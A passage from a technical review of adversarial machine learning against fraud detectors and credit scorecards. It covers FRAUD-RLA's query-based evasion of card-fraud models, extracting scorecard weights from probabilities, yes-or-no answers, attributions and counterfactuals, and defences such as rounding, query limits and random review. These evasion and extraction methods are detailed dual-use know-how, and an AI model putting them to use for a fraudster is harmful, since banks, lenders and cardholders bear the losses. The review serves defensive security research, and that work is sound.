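The best experimental case for keeping something secret concerns neither the weights nor the data, but whether the owner has trained the model to resist attacks. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, ran nine transfer attacks on image classifiers, using 181 models in all. Attackers generally did better when their substitute matched the target, defended against defended and ordinary against ordinary. These are the target's average error rates under one of the stronger attacks, on the ImageNet photographs:

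| Attacker's substitute | Ordinary target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.2% | 30.0% |
| Defended | 34.8% | 36.4% |

If the owner announces a defence, the attacker uses a defended substitute, and the owner's model has an error rate of 36.4%. If the owner says nothing and the attacker wrongly expects an ordinary model, the rate is 30.0%, barely above the 28.3% error rate of defended models without an attack. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, the same mistake reduces the error rate from 29.5% to 15.7%.

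A sensible attacker will expect a defence, however, so Fenaux and colleagues treated the choice of model as a game in which each side knows the other's options but not its decision. On ImageNet, the owner's best strategy is to use an ordinary model 21.5% of the time and a defended one otherwise, which leaves the attacker unsure which substitute to build. The error rate is then 36.1%, so concealment gains the owner about a third of a percentage point. Across nine attacks and two image datasets, concealment helped in 11 of 18 cases, by at most 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose the best of the nine attacks, concealment gained the owner 0.18 points on ImageNet and nothing on CIFAR-10.

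Even that small gain requires the owner to run an undefended model some of the time. A bank that always defends its detector and keeps the defense secret benefits from the secrecy only if the attacker guesses wrong. A lender that switched between models at random would also give identical applicants different answers, and might have to explain why.

The larger gains from a wrong guess may not carry over to tabular data either. An image attack can change every pixel slightly, whereas the Milan thief controls only an amount and a time, so attacks built on two different substitutes have less room to differ. Defended image models also seem to have a lot in common, since attacks transfer easily between them, but defended tabular models may not, because adversarial training affected Simonetto and colleagues' five networks so differently. An attacker who learned that a lender had defended its model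 would still have little idea which substitute to train.

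## FRAUD-RLA: learning from accepted and declined payments alone

A substitute model needs training data, which banks rarely release. A thief without that data can still try payments and see which ones go through. In *FRAUD-RLA*, Daniele Lunghi and four co-authors designed an attack that works this way, without access to the model's weights, its scores or past records. With the card's history hidden from the attacker, 97% of the attack's payments got past a neural network, but only 28% got past a random forest.

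### What the thief controls, knows and can't see

The researchers divide the fields of a payment into three groups. The thief chooses the controllable fields, such as the amount. The thief can see the known fields, such as the card number, but can't change them. The unknown fields are mostly aggregates of the card's or terminal's history. The Milan thief could see a month of the victim's transfers through malware, but someone who buys a stolen card number usually can't see the card's past payments. Lunghi's (2025) doctoral thesis models fraudsters' behaviour using real industrial data, and the results suggest that fraudsters know little about the cards they steal.

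*FRAUD-RLA* treats card fraud as a partial exception to the principle that security shouldn't rely on secrecy. A skilled thief could obtain almost any detail, for instance by deceiving an employee, but probably not on a large enough scale to threaten the payment system. The model's weights also change whenever the bank updates it. The researchers therefore assume that the thief may know how the bank computes its fields, but not the weights or a card's history.

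This argument is stronger for the histories than for the weights, because a thief needs a new history for each card but can reuse one stolen copy of the weights across cards, at least until the bank retrains the model.

### How the attack learns

The attack uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually favours those that earn a reward. Each round has four steps:

1. The simulation supplies the known and unknown fields of a new payment, and the thief sees only the known ones.
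2. A small neural network proposes a bell curve for each controllable field, and the thief draws a value from each curve.
3. The detector accepts the payment, which earns a reward of 1, or declines it, which earns 0.
4. The network shifts its curves towards values that did better than expected.

Suppose the network centres the amount on €100 and predicts that 30% of payments will succeed. A payment of €60 goes through, which is 0.7 better than predicted, and a payment of €130 fails, which is 0.3 worse. Training therefore moves the centre below €100. The training method, proximal policy optimisation, limits each shift so that a few lucky payments don't determine the strategy. The network also learns how wide the curves should be and which values to combine, such as large amounts with luxury shops.

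Every attempt is a real payment, so the thief has to balance exploring against earning. Repeating the €60 payment earns money now, while trying other amounts may reveal a better one but risks more declines. Attacks designed for images, such as HopSkipJump, don't account for this trade-off. They use roughly the same number of queries on every record, however much the attacker has already learned.

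FRAUD-RLA compares its attack with mimicry, in which the thief imitates genuine payments. The thief fits a simple statistical distribution to a sample of them and draws the controllable fields from it. The thief needs that sample, but doesn't need to know which payments were fraudulent or learn from declines. On simulated payments, a sample of 1,000 worked about as well as the whole training set.

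### Success rates and declined payments

The first experiment used simulated payments, whose fields have a clear meaning. The table shows the cumulative share of attempts that the detector accepted, so the later figures include the early failures. The last column gives the best result from several versions of mimicry.

| Hidden history | Detector | First 300 | First 1,000 | First 4,000 | Mimicry |
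|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random forest | 15% | 37% | 75% | 86% |
| None | Neural network | 72% | 86% | 89% | 90% |
| Terminal | Random forest | 12% | 28% | 53% | 57% |
| Terminal | Neural network | 64% | 85% | 91% | 60% |
| Customer | Random forest | 32% | 57% | 74% | 66% |
| Customer | Neural network | 79% | 90% | 92% | 75% |
| Both | Random forest | 24% | 25% | 28% | 26% |
| Both | Neural network | 80% | 93% | 97% | 33% |

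In the rows with no hidden history, the thief can set every field, including the aggregated ones, which nobody with a stolen card can do. Even so, the thief had hundreds of payments declined while learning to get past the forest. Only 15% of the first 300 attempts succeeded, so about 255 were declined. The forest missed 18% of frauds in ordinary testing, so at first the thief did slightly worse than one who didn't adapt. After 4,000 attempts, about 1,000 payments had been declined, though about 88% of the last 3,000 succeeded. Mimicry reached 86% without any learning, so a sample of 1,000 genuine payments let the thief avoid hundreds of declines.

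The rows with both histories hidden are the most realistic. The thief learned almost nothing against the forest, and even the last 3,000 attempts succeeded only about 29% of the time. The neural network declined about 60 of the first 300 attempts but only about ten of the next 700. A thief who controls every field could eventually do at least as well against the network but has more combinations to search, so the higher success rate with fewer controllable fields doesn't mean that hiding the histories weakened the network.

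The hidden histories reduced the attack's success rate against the forest from 75% to 28%. They would still protect the bank if the model's weights leaked, because they describe the card and the terminal and are not part of the model.

The researchers conclude that neural networks are less robust than random forests. A possible reason is that a network can let one favourable field outweigh several suspicious ones, whereas each tree in a forest has only one vote. The forest's answer also stays the same until a field crosses a threshold, so a thief who sees only decisions has little to learn from. But Kantchelian and colleagues found random forests among the easiest models to evade when the attacker could read the trees, at least on images of digits. The forest may therefore depend on secrecy more than the network does. An attack on the same payments by someone who could read the models would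 test this, but the researchers didn't include one.

The declines can be turned into money. Suppose each decline blocks a card that cost $20, and the thief uses each card until that happens. If a share s of payments succeeds, each success has to bring in at least

20 × (1 − s) / s

dollars to pay for the lost cards. Over the first 300 attempts against the forest, with no hidden history, this is $113 per success. Over all 4,000 it falls to $6.67, but the thief must first pay for the 255 cards lost at the start, which cost $5,100. With both histories hidden, the figure over 4,000 attempts is $51 against the forest and 62 cents against the network.

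*Detecting Fraud in Adversarial Environments* (Mead, Lewris and colleagues, 2018) uses data from a large financial institution, in which the median fraudulent payment was $15 and three quarters were at or below $50. Few frauds of that size would cover the cost of attacking the forest. A thief can try a larger payment, but it may be more likely to fail.

### How realistic the test was

The thief's reward is 1 for any accepted payment, whatever the amount, so the attack might have learned to make payments too small to be worth using a stolen card. The researchers don't report the amounts of its payments. They also didn't adapt the attack to categorical fields such as the type of shop. The neural network's 97% may therefore include payments that a real thief couldn't make or wouldn't want to make.

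The researchers balanced the data so that half the payments were fraudulent. On the simulated payments, the forest's precision of 95% and recall of 82% imply that it flagged about 4% of genuine payments. If only 0.17% of payments were fraudulent, as in the European card data from 2013, about 97% of its alerts would be false. A real bank would have to flag only the more suspicious payments, which would help the thief.

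The detector combined one model with one rule, which rejected a payment if any field was among the 10% most extreme values in the training data. Taken literally, this rule would block many genuine customers. It is also hard to reconcile with the results on the European card payments. In one setting the thief couldn't change three quarters of the fields, yet 96% of payments got past the neural network. If the rule had covered even one of those fixed fields, it should have rejected about a tenth of payments. Presumably it covered only the fields the thief chose, or was looser than described.

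The main fields in the European data are also anonymised components, so the researchers assigned fields to the three groups at random. With a quarter of the fields controllable, the attack's success rate over 4,000 attempts was 64% to 69% against the forest and 96% against the network. The results show that the attack can cope with missing information, but they don't measure the risk to a bank, because no thief can set a random quarter of these components and leave the rest alone.

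A test on artificial clusters of points has the same limitation but shows the difference between the models clearly. Both detectors classified the easiest dataset almost perfectly before the attack. When the attacker controlled a quarter of the fields and couldn't see half of them, the success rate was 3% against the forest and 96% against the network. A bank couldn't have predicted this gap from the detectors' ordinary accuracy.

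Other simplifications helped the thief. The simulation didn't track individual cards, so a decline never made a card unusable, and earlier attempts didn't affect a card's history. The detector always returned its true decision immediately, no investigator blocked a card after an accepted payment, and the model never changed. But the attack used the same settings for every dataset and detector, so a thief who could tune them might learn faster.

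### Earlier attacks on fraud and credit models

In *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2021), Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues at Sony adapted three image attacks to financial records. ZOO uses the model's scores, while Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump need only its decisions. The researchers tested all three on a boosted-tree model trained on German Credit, a set of 1,000 loan applications, starting from 82 risky applications that the model had correctly rejected.

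None of the three original attacks succeeded, because the software treated any risk below 0.5 as an approval, while the lender's cut-off was 0.192. Once the researchers corrected the cut-off, all three succeeded every time. One rejected applicant had a risk of 0.275, so the original software would have changed nothing. Changing one field, the status of the applicant's checking account, reduced the risk to 0.127 and got the loan approved.

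A thief who learns from real decisions doesn't need to know the cut-off, because each approval or refusal already takes it into account. The jump from 0% to 100% therefore doesn't show that hiding the cut-off would stop such a thief. Hiding it is more useful against someone who works on a substitute model and has to guess when to stop. Cartella and colleagues don't report how many queries the attacks used, so we can tell little from the 100% about how much effort they took.

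Their test on a live system is more informative. They used a substitute model to alter 44 fraudulent transactions and submitted them to an unnamed production system. The system gave 35 of them a lower risk score than the originals but automatically accepted only six, or 14%. With such a small sample, the true rate could plausibly be from about 5% to 27%. If each of the 38 failures had cost a $20 card, each success would have needed to bring in about $127 to cover them. The attackers had the training data, so an outsider might do worse.

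*Black-Box Attack-Based Security Evaluation Framework for Credit Card Fraud Detection Models* (2023) also relies on transfer, but uses semi-supervised learning, which needs fewer labelled records. On two real datasets, six detectors trained on labelled frauds lost most of their ability to catch fraud, while two unsupervised detectors, which learn without such labels, lost less of it. This is a reason to test both kinds, though an unsupervised detector may catch less ordinary fraud.

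Lunghi, Simitsis and Bontempi (2024) tested existing attacks under the conditions of card fraud and found that choosing values at random outperformed all of them. A bank that tests its detector only with standard attack software could therefore overestimate how secure the detector is.

### Query limits, blocked cards and retraining

A limit on attempts works much better for some detectors than for others. If a bank had stopped the thief after 300 attempts, with both histories hidden, about 72 payments would have got past the forest and 240 past the neural network. The limit is hard to enforce because a thief can spread the attempts over many cards and shops. The bank would need to recognise that the payments belong together, perhaps from a shared device.

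Declined payments make the attack easier to notice. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), a critique of research on evasion, argues that even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender. In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, the model flagged between 50% and 84% of the queries from five standard decision-based attacks on photographs. FRAUD-RLA triggers proportionally fewer declines because it is rewarded for avoiding them. When both histories were hidden, the simulated bank's neural network declined 20% of the attack's first 300 payments.

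Attackers can also adapt when declines become more expensive. They can test points closer to the accepted record instead of halfway between it and a declined one, which takes more queries but causes fewer declines. *Rewriting the Budget* estimates that if a flagged query costs 1,000 times as much as an unflagged one, this cautious search reduces the total cost by about 60%. Blocking a card after a decline is still a useful defence because the attacker still bears the remaining 40%.

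Changing the detector makes what a fraudster has learned less useful. Mead and colleagues simulated a fraudster who chooses between small and large payments on each stolen card and loses the card at the first decline. Each card costs $50, a small payment earns $5 and a large one earns $50. They capped each card at five payments because the institution had caught 84% of compromised accounts by that point.

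With a fixed cut-off, the fraudster soon found the best strategy. Changing the cut-off every 64 cards reduced the fraudster's share of the possible profit, and changing it every 32 or 16 cards reduced it further. Changing it more often than every 16 cards did not clearly reduce it any more. In one run, the fraudster found the best strategy after about 100 cards but lost the advantage when the cut-off changed.

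The simulated fraudster was slow to adapt, however, because the program averaged the results from all previous cards, giving old and new ones equal weight. A fraudster who paid more attention to recent declines would probably recover faster. The detector was also weak, with three inputs and a ROC AUC of 0.64. Changing the cut-off has drawbacks for the bank too, since a lower one blocks more genuine customers and a higher one lets more fraud through. Mead and colleagues don't measure these effects.

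Retraining changes more than the cut-off. If a bank retrains every two weeks, a thief who needs 1,000 attempts has to make about 71 a day to finish before the next update, and one who needs 4,000 has to make about 286. This is a serious obstacle for someone with a few cards, but less so for a large fraud ring. The new model may also behave much like the old one, in which case the thief can start from the previous strategy. But as the thief settles on a few kinds of payment that succeed, cardholders will report many similar frauds, and the bank can train on them. *FRAUD-RLA* doesn't test how the attack and the retraining would affect each other over time.

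Some real fraudsters do react to declines, though more simply than FRAUD-RLA. In *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, He, Han and colleagues (2026) searched payments at Ant International, a digital payments company, for users who tried several cards at one amount and, after repeated failures, tried several more at an amount at least 20% lower. The pattern appeared in 35 of 885 eligible payment sequences that ended in fraud (4%) and in 4 of 1,604 that ended in a legitimate payment (0.25%). The search covered only this pattern and needed at least six consecutive payments by the same user, so it would miss a fraudster who used a separate account for each card.

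He and colleagues also used real fraud sequences to train a simulated fraudster that responds to declines, and added its payments to the detectors' training data. In a 30-day test on live payments, the retrained detectors caught 393 more fraudulent payments and prevented $9,738 in losses. That is about $25 per payment, less than the $51 the thief would need from each success to cover the cards lost to the forest.

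## Copying a scoring model from its answers and explanations

The thief in *FRAUD-RLA* learned which payments go through without working out the model. In model extraction, an attacker goes further and reconstructs the model, exactly or approximately, from its answers. They can then plan an evasion offline, much as if the weights had leaked. The number of queries this takes depends on the type of model and how much information each answer contains. Four queries can be enough to extract a simple scorecard that returns exact probabilities.

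### Solving for the weights

In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues copied models they had trained in their own accounts at Amazon and BigML, two companies that sold predictions online.

Logistic regression was the easiest target. Anyone can convert its probability p back into the weighted sum z:

z = ln(p / (1 − p))

Each exact probability therefore gives one linear equation in the unknown weights. A model with d fields has d weights and a constant, so d + 1 well-chosen queries are enough. The scorecard from the first section has three fields and needs four:

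| Utilisation | Enquiries | Months in job | Default probability | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1192 | −2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.7311 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.1824 | −1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 0.0474 | −3 |

The first row gives the constant, −2. Subtracting it from the second and third rows gives the weights on utilisation (3) and enquiries (0.5). The last row, with 50 months, is 1 lower than the first, so the weight on each month is −0.02.

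Across six datasets, two of them synthetic, the attack needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies agreed with the originals on every record tested. At Google's prices at the time, a copy would have cost less than ten cents. Neural networks took longer to copy because their equations have no direct solution. It took 11,125 queries to copy one with 2,225 unknown weights at more than 99.9% agreement.

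### When the answer is only yes or no

A lender that returns only its decision reveals much less. For the declined applicant, with two enquiries and 20 months in the job, the approval point for utilisation is 0.467. An attacker who starts with the range 0 to 0.8 and halves it with each answer can find that point to within 0.001 in ten answers.

Repeating the search for other applicants shows how the fields trade off. With one enquiry instead of two, the approval point is 0.633, so one fewer enquiry offsets 0.167 more utilisation. With 50 months in the job instead of 20, it is 0.667, so 30 more months offset 0.2 more utilisation. The thirty answers so far are enough to locate the whole boundary between approval and refusal. Someone who only wants a loan doesn't need the default probabilities, which the answers can't reveal because doubling every weight and the constant would leave each decision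 unchanged.

Tramèr and colleagues found that an older method based on searches like this took about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as solving equations. Another method needs fewer queries. It trains a rough copy, queries the records for which the copy's predictions are least certain, and retrains. It reached more than 99% agreement with the original model after 827 queries on average. Hiding a linear model's scores therefore increased the number of queries needed to copy it about 20-fold, but copying is still feasible wherever queries are free.

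### Trees, ensembles and rough copies

A decision tree gives the same score to every record that ends in the same leaf, so the attacker has no equations to solve. Tramèr and colleagues used the exact confidence value to identify the leaf. Their path-finding attack starts with one record and changes one field at a time, halving intervals to find where the confidence value changes. Each change marks a threshold and leads to a new leaf, which the attack explores in the same way.

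"Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs" tests a copying attack on a BigML decision tree trained on the German Credit data, with 11 fields and 26 leaves. Copying the tree exactly took 1,722 queries, or 1,150 (about ten minutes) when the attacker left some fields blank. BigML's software stopped at the first question in the tree that needed a missing field, which let the attacker read the tree from the top down.

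An ensemble is much harder to copy because its score adds up the values of hundreds of leaves. A jump in the score shows that some tree has a threshold there, but not which tree, or what else that tree checks. For example, if a model has 200 fields with 20 thresholds each, finding each threshold to within a thousandth of the field's range takes about ten queries, or about 40,000 for all of them. Those queries still don't reveal how the fields interact. The thresholds on two fields divide the records into 441 groups, and those on six fields divide them into about 86 million. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that attackers would get only a coarse approximation of an ensemble, but they didn't test this.

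A rough copy of the model may be enough for evasion. An applicant who can change two fields only needs to know how those two affect their own application, so errors elsewhere in the copy don't matter. Tramèr and colleagues cite experiments on neural networks in which copies that agreed with the target only about 80% of the time still produced attacks that usually worked on it.

A copy can agree with the lender's model on most applicants and still be of little use to an evader. If the model declines one applicant in ten, a copy that approves everyone agrees with it 90% of the time. Most applicants also score far from the cut-off, where a copy can easily match the model, but an evader wants to know exactly where the cut-off is.

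### Reasons and feature attributions

When a lender has to explain a refusal, the least detailed explanation names the fields that counted most against the applicant. In *CUTPURSE*, Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a ranking helps someone copy a model. They used two common explanation methods: SHAP, which divides a score among the fields, and LIME, which fits a simple model around one record.

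The original attack changed the fields that the explanation ranked highest. When the researchers chose fields at random instead, the copies were just as good. Across 30 combinations of dataset and model, using the ranking lowered agreement between the copy and the original model by an average of 0.2 percentage points for SHAP and 0.6 for LIME. LIME also reports the range that each value falls in, and using the ends of those ranges raised agreement by 6.7 points on average and by up to 41. But by default these ends are quartiles of the data given to LIME, and attackers with similar data could calculate equally useful ones themselves.

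This is reassuring for a lender that gives only its main reasons. But none of the six datasets was about credit, and the attacker also saw the model's probabilities, which may have left little for the explanations to add.

Exact attributions, by contrast, can reveal the weights of a linear scorecard. The SHAP value for utilisation, measured on z, is the weight on utilisation times the applicant's difference from average utilisation. If the average is 0.3, an applicant at 0.8 gets 1.5 and one at 0.7 gets 1.2. Dividing the difference in SHAP values, 0.3, by the difference in utilisation, 0.1, gives the weight, 3. Magara and colleagues didn't test this use of attributions.

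Some explanations give the gradient directly. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a review of 25 attacks that use explanations, describes how one gradient reveals every weight of a linear model. In an experiment on handwritten digits, ten gradients were as useful to the attacker as 1,000 labels.

### "You would have been approved if ..."

A counterfactual explanation tells an applicant what change would have reversed the decision. An applicant who is told "You would have been approved with a utilisation of 0.467" learns from one sentence the value that took ten yes-or-no answers to find.

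Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*, prove that a single counterfactual can reveal the whole boundary of a linear model. This requires the lender to report the approved record nearest to the applicant's by straight-line distance, with every field free to take any value. The recommended changes are then in the same proportions as the model's weights, because the shortest route to a flat boundary meets it at a right angle.

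No lender would give that advice, because it includes telling the declined applicant to make 0.054 fewer enquiries. A lender that measures distance by adding up the changes in each field would usually recommend changing just one field. Otto and colleagues show that p + 1 counterfactuals are then enough to copy a model with p fields, or four for the scorecard. Adding a safety margin, so that the applicant is still approved if they fall slightly short of the recommended change, gives little protection because the attacker only needs to add an ordinary query alongside each counterfactual.

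Dissanayake and Dutta (2024), in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, studied a more realistic lender, which uses a neural network and gives counterfactuals only to people it refuses. An earlier attack, in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (2020), treated each counterfactual as an ordinary approved record. Training tends to keep a model's boundary some distance from the records, so the copy approved people whom the lender would refuse. Dissanayake and Dutta instead placed each counterfactual at the cut-off and penalised the copy only if it classified that record as refused.

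With 400 queries, their copy agreed with the target on 99% of test records from a dataset of credit-card defaults, compared with 89% for the earlier method. On HELOC, a set of home-equity credit applications, it reached 96%, compared with 91%. Agreement fell by only one or two points when the copy used a different network design from the target's. Both methods use counterfactuals, so these results don't show how much the counterfactuals contributed. Gaikwad (2026), in *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries*, compared copying with and without counterfactuals on seven classification tasks and found that adding a counterfactual to each decision reduced the queries needed by a factor of up to 200.

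A lender can choose what kind of counterfactual to give. Dissanayake and Dutta compared six kinds on the HELOC data:

| Counterfactual | Agreement, 100 queries | Agreement, 200 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest approved record | 95% | 96% |
| Changes as few fields as possible | 95% | 96% |
| Changes only fields the applicant can change | 94% | 95% |
| Most similar approved customer | 95% | 96% |
| Includes a safety margin | 92% | 95% |
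| Generated to resemble a realistic applicant | 80% | 82% |

Only the last kind of explanation made copying the model noticeably harder. All except the first kind often lay well past the cut-off, so applicants who followed them would change more than they needed to, and most of these explanations would give the lender almost no secrecy in return.

Attackers can also use counterfactuals to copy tree models exactly, including ensembles, as *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) shows. The attack queries the model with the record at the centre of a region and receives the nearest record with a different decision. That record reveals a threshold, so the attack splits the region there and repeats the process in each part. It stops splitting a region when no record in it gets a different decision.

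The three-tree model from the FraudBench section shows how this works. Suppose utilisation runs from 0 to 1 and months in the job from 0 to 240. The model approves the central applicant, at 0.5 and 120 months, and the nearest refusal is at a utilisation of 0.75. The model refuses everyone above 0.75, so the attacker needs no more queries there. Below 0.75, the next counterfactual reveals the remaining thresholds, at a utilisation of 0.5 and 24 months. One query for each remaining region completes the copy. The attacker learns that the model approves applicants with utilisation below 0.5, or below 0.75 if they have at least 24 months in the job, but not that it uses three trees to do so.

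Copying a random forest of 100 trees, with about 6,900 nodes, took only 130 queries on average. But the data came from COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, and had just five fields, three of them yes-or-no questions. In the worst case, the number of queries multiplies with each additional field. Khouna and colleagues also tested single trees on two credit datasets, where their attack again outperformed the alternatives, but didn't test forests on them. The attacker must also be able to ask for the nearest counterfactual within any region they choose. Magara and colleagues point out that real services rarely allow this.

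### Defences

A lender loses little by rounding its scores, but an attacker could still copy this scorecard closely. If it returned whole percentages, the four queries would give 0.12, 0.73, 0.18 and 0.05, and the attacker would calculate weights of 2.99, 0.48 and −0.019. The copy would put the declined applicant's approval point at 0.476 instead of 0.467, an error that a small safety margin would cover. Tramèr and colleagues got similar results with logistic regressions for several classes. Rounding to four or five decimal places had no effect on their attack, and even with two places it worked much better than an attack using labels alone.

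Rounding worked better for trees. Rounding confidence values to three or four decimal places gave some leaves the same value, which severely weakened the attack on most of the classification trees, including the German Credit tree. Rounding does nothing against an attacker who doesn't use the scores, as *AUTOLYCUS* (2023) found for its explanation-guided attack. In an image test reported in *QUEEN* (2024), rounding to one decimal place reduced the copy's accuracy only from 87.4% to 86.8%.

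Query limits are more effective when copying a model takes many queries. A limit of 100 would stop the average attack using yes-or-no answers on a linear model, but not the average attack using exact scores. Frequent retraining has the same weakness, since an attacker who needs only 41 queries can make a new copy after each update. Attackers can also spread queries over many accounts. Gaikwad cites a case from February 2026 in which the AI company Anthropic attributed about 16 million exchanges with its chatbot to three competitors. They had used some 24,000 fraudulent accounts, averaging fewer than 700 exchanges per account.

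Another way to discourage queries is to make each one require extra computing. Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, make users solve a puzzle before they see an answer, and set harder puzzles for queries that reveal more. This increased the attacker's computing effort by up to 100 times and an ordinary user's by up to two times. The extra computing would hardly hinder someone who needed only four answers.

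Probing detectors rely on attackers' queries looking unusual. One well-known detector checks whether a client's successive queries depart from a normal distribution, but *SODA* (2023) points out that it starts only after 100 queries. An attacker solving for a logistic regression has usually finished by then. The four scorecard queries wouldn't look unusual, since each could describe a real person. A borrower who tries several loan amounts to see what they can afford behaves much like an attacker halving an interval. Detectors of this kind examine only the queries, as *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) notes, so they can't identify what someone does with the answers.

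Distorting the answers can work very well in experiments. On the same images, *QUEEN*'s defence, which alters answers according to how sensitive the query is, reduced the copy's accuracy to 10%, the same as guessing among ten classes. But a lender that did this would give some honest applicants false scores. Adding noise to explanations has a similar drawback. *AUTOLYCUS* found that enough noise to hinder copying damaged the explanations more than it weakened the attack.

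A lender can also withhold some answers, for example by sending applications to manual review. Gaikwad compares two ways of choosing which 30% of payments a fraud filter should review. Reviewing the payments closest to the cut-off works well against someone who already knows the model, because they can't get a payment accepted just inside the cut-off. But it helps someone who is trying to copy the model, since they learn from every review that the payment is near the cut-off. Reviewing payments at random doesn't reveal this, but 70% of borderline payments then get an immediate decision.

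Random review can force a copier to make far more queries in the worst case, but Gaikwad shows that this advantage disappears for linear models on many ordinary kinds of data. In the scorecard example, an attacker who needs ten answers and loses 30% of attempts to random review makes about 14 attempts. Many lenders would naturally review borderline cases, which protects them better if the weights have already leaked than if the weights are still secret.

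### Formal applications and eligibility checkers

Most of these experiments assume that the attacker can submit any record and get an immediate answer. Someone making a formal loan application has less control over the record. They can lie about their job, but utilisation and enquiries come from the credit bureau, so one person couldn't submit the four records that solve the scorecard. If each application adds an enquiry, the declined applicant can't be approved at any utilisation after three refusals, long before they have ten answers. An approval also ends the search, because the applicant now has the loan. Only someone planning many applications, such as a fraud ring, has much reason to continue.

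People can still pool the answers they have already received. Dissanayake and Dutta suggest that applicants might use crowdsourced decisions to estimate their chances before applying, because applying for credit cards can lower a credit score. Their attack used 400 queries, and 400 people could supply that many answers by each sharing the result of one application. A broker who handles thousands of applications already has that many results.

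Decisions can reveal information about a model even if nobody chose them as queries. Otto and colleagues work out which other decisions follow from a given set of answers. If a linear scorecard approves one applicant with a utilisation of 0.2, two enquiries and 10 months in the job, and another with a utilisation of 0.6, no enquiries and 30 months in the job, it must also approve an applicant halfway between them, with a utilisation of 0.4, one enquiry and 20 months in the job.

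An eligibility checker that gives free quotes without recording an enquiry is much closer to the conditions in the experiments. If users type in every field themselves and see an exact probability, copying a logistic regression takes one more query than there are fields. A checker that retrieves the bureau's data and answers only "likely" or "unlikely" reveals far less, because users can change only what they state themselves, such as income or time in the job. But those are also the fields a dishonest applicant would lie about, and about ten free answers are enough to find how far one of them must be misstated to get a "likely".

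## TabPFN and TabICL: models whose weights are public

A tabular foundation model is a neural network that its developers train once, mostly on synthetic tables, and that can then classify rows from tables it has never seen. A lender gives the network a few thousand past loans with their outcomes (the context) and a new application, and the network returns a default probability without further training. Every lender using the same version has the same weights. If anyone can download those weights, an attacker doesn't need to copy the model through queries, and the lender can keep only the context, the features and the threshold secret.

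### How the context produces a decision

The latest version of TabPFN computes the probability as a weighted vote (Alparslan, 2026, *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*). The network gives each context row a weight based on its relevance to the new row, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose the context holds only four loans. The two that ended in default get weights of 0.4 and 0.3, and the two that borrowers repaid get 0.2 and 0.1, so the applicant's default probability is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. If the applicant lies about their job and the weights change to 0.25, 0.2, 0.35 and 0.2, the probability falls to 0.45.

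TabICL works differently from TabPFN. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) found that averaging TabICL's internal representations of each class and assigning a new row to the nearest average reproduced nearly all of its accuracy. In both models, the effect of a false entry depends on the context as well as the weights, so an attacker who has the right weights but uses a different context computes gradients for a somewhat different model.

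### Which versions are open

According to the developers' technical report *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), anyone can download the standard and "Fast" versions for research and evaluation, but the "Plus" and "Thinking" versions require a commercial licence. The open licence described in *TabPFN-3* (2026), the report on the previous version, forbids using the model or its outputs in production. A lender that follows these terms would need a commercial licence, and might then run a version whose weights are not public. An attacker would still have a closely related model as a useful starting point. TabICL's weights are also available, and Biloš and colleagues edited them in their experiments.

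Banks are taking an interest in these models. Biloš and colleagues work at Morgan Stanley, and the bank BGL BNP Paribas helped fund the main study of evasion, discussed next. Neither paper reports a bank using the models to make decisions.

### Attacks on loans, phishing sites and patients

In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) attacked TabPFNv2 and the first TabICL on three datasets: 1.2 million Lending Club loans, 11,430 web addresses (half of them phishing sites), and 91,713 intensive-care patients, whose survival the models had to predict. The context held at most 10,000 rows. The attacker knew the weights and the context, and had to produce records that obeyed the rules of the data. In the loan records, the attacker could not change 19 fields that Lending Club controls.

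The attack first ran CAPGD, the gradient method used in FraudBench, and then MOEVA, the search that needs only the model's scores. The table shows the percentage of defaulters, phishing sites and patient deaths that each model correctly identified.

| Model | Loans: unattacked | Loans: attacked | Phishing: unattacked | Phishing: attacked | Patients: unattacked | Patients: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
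| TabPFNv2 | 59.7 | 9.0 | 97.1 | 25.2 | 70.7 | 30.8 |
| TabICL | 59.6 | 10.2 | 96.7 | 20.2 | 75.5 | 30.5 |
| XGBoost | 67.9 | 10.3 | 97.4 | 16.3 | 80.4 | 35.7 |
| Random forest | 64.6 | 27.5 | 95.9 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 11.0 |
| STG | 66.0 | 52.6 | 93.3 | 56.9 | 77.6 | 63.6 |

On the loan data, TabPFNv2 missed 85% of the defaulters it had previously caught. On HELOC, the home-equity credit data, its catch rate fell from 73.5% to 0.3%.

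Reading examples from a context doesn't seem to make a model unusually fragile. Djilani and colleagues conclude that foundation models are "significantly more vulnerable than specialised models", which is true compared with STG, the most robust network on the loans. But XGBoost did about as badly as TabPFNv2, and the four other specialised networks caught under 6% of defaulters under attack.

The attacker's gain from having the weights is harder to measure. TabPFNv2 still caught 22.4% of defaulters under the gradient attack alone, and adding the search lowered this to 9.0%. XGBoost has no useful gradient, so its fall to 10.3% came from the search alone. Djilani and colleagues don't report a search-only result for TabPFNv2. They also ran each foundation model as a single network instead of the usual ensemble. They checked that this made little difference to ordinary accuracy, but didn't check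 whether it affected robustness.

### Using TabPFN to attack other models

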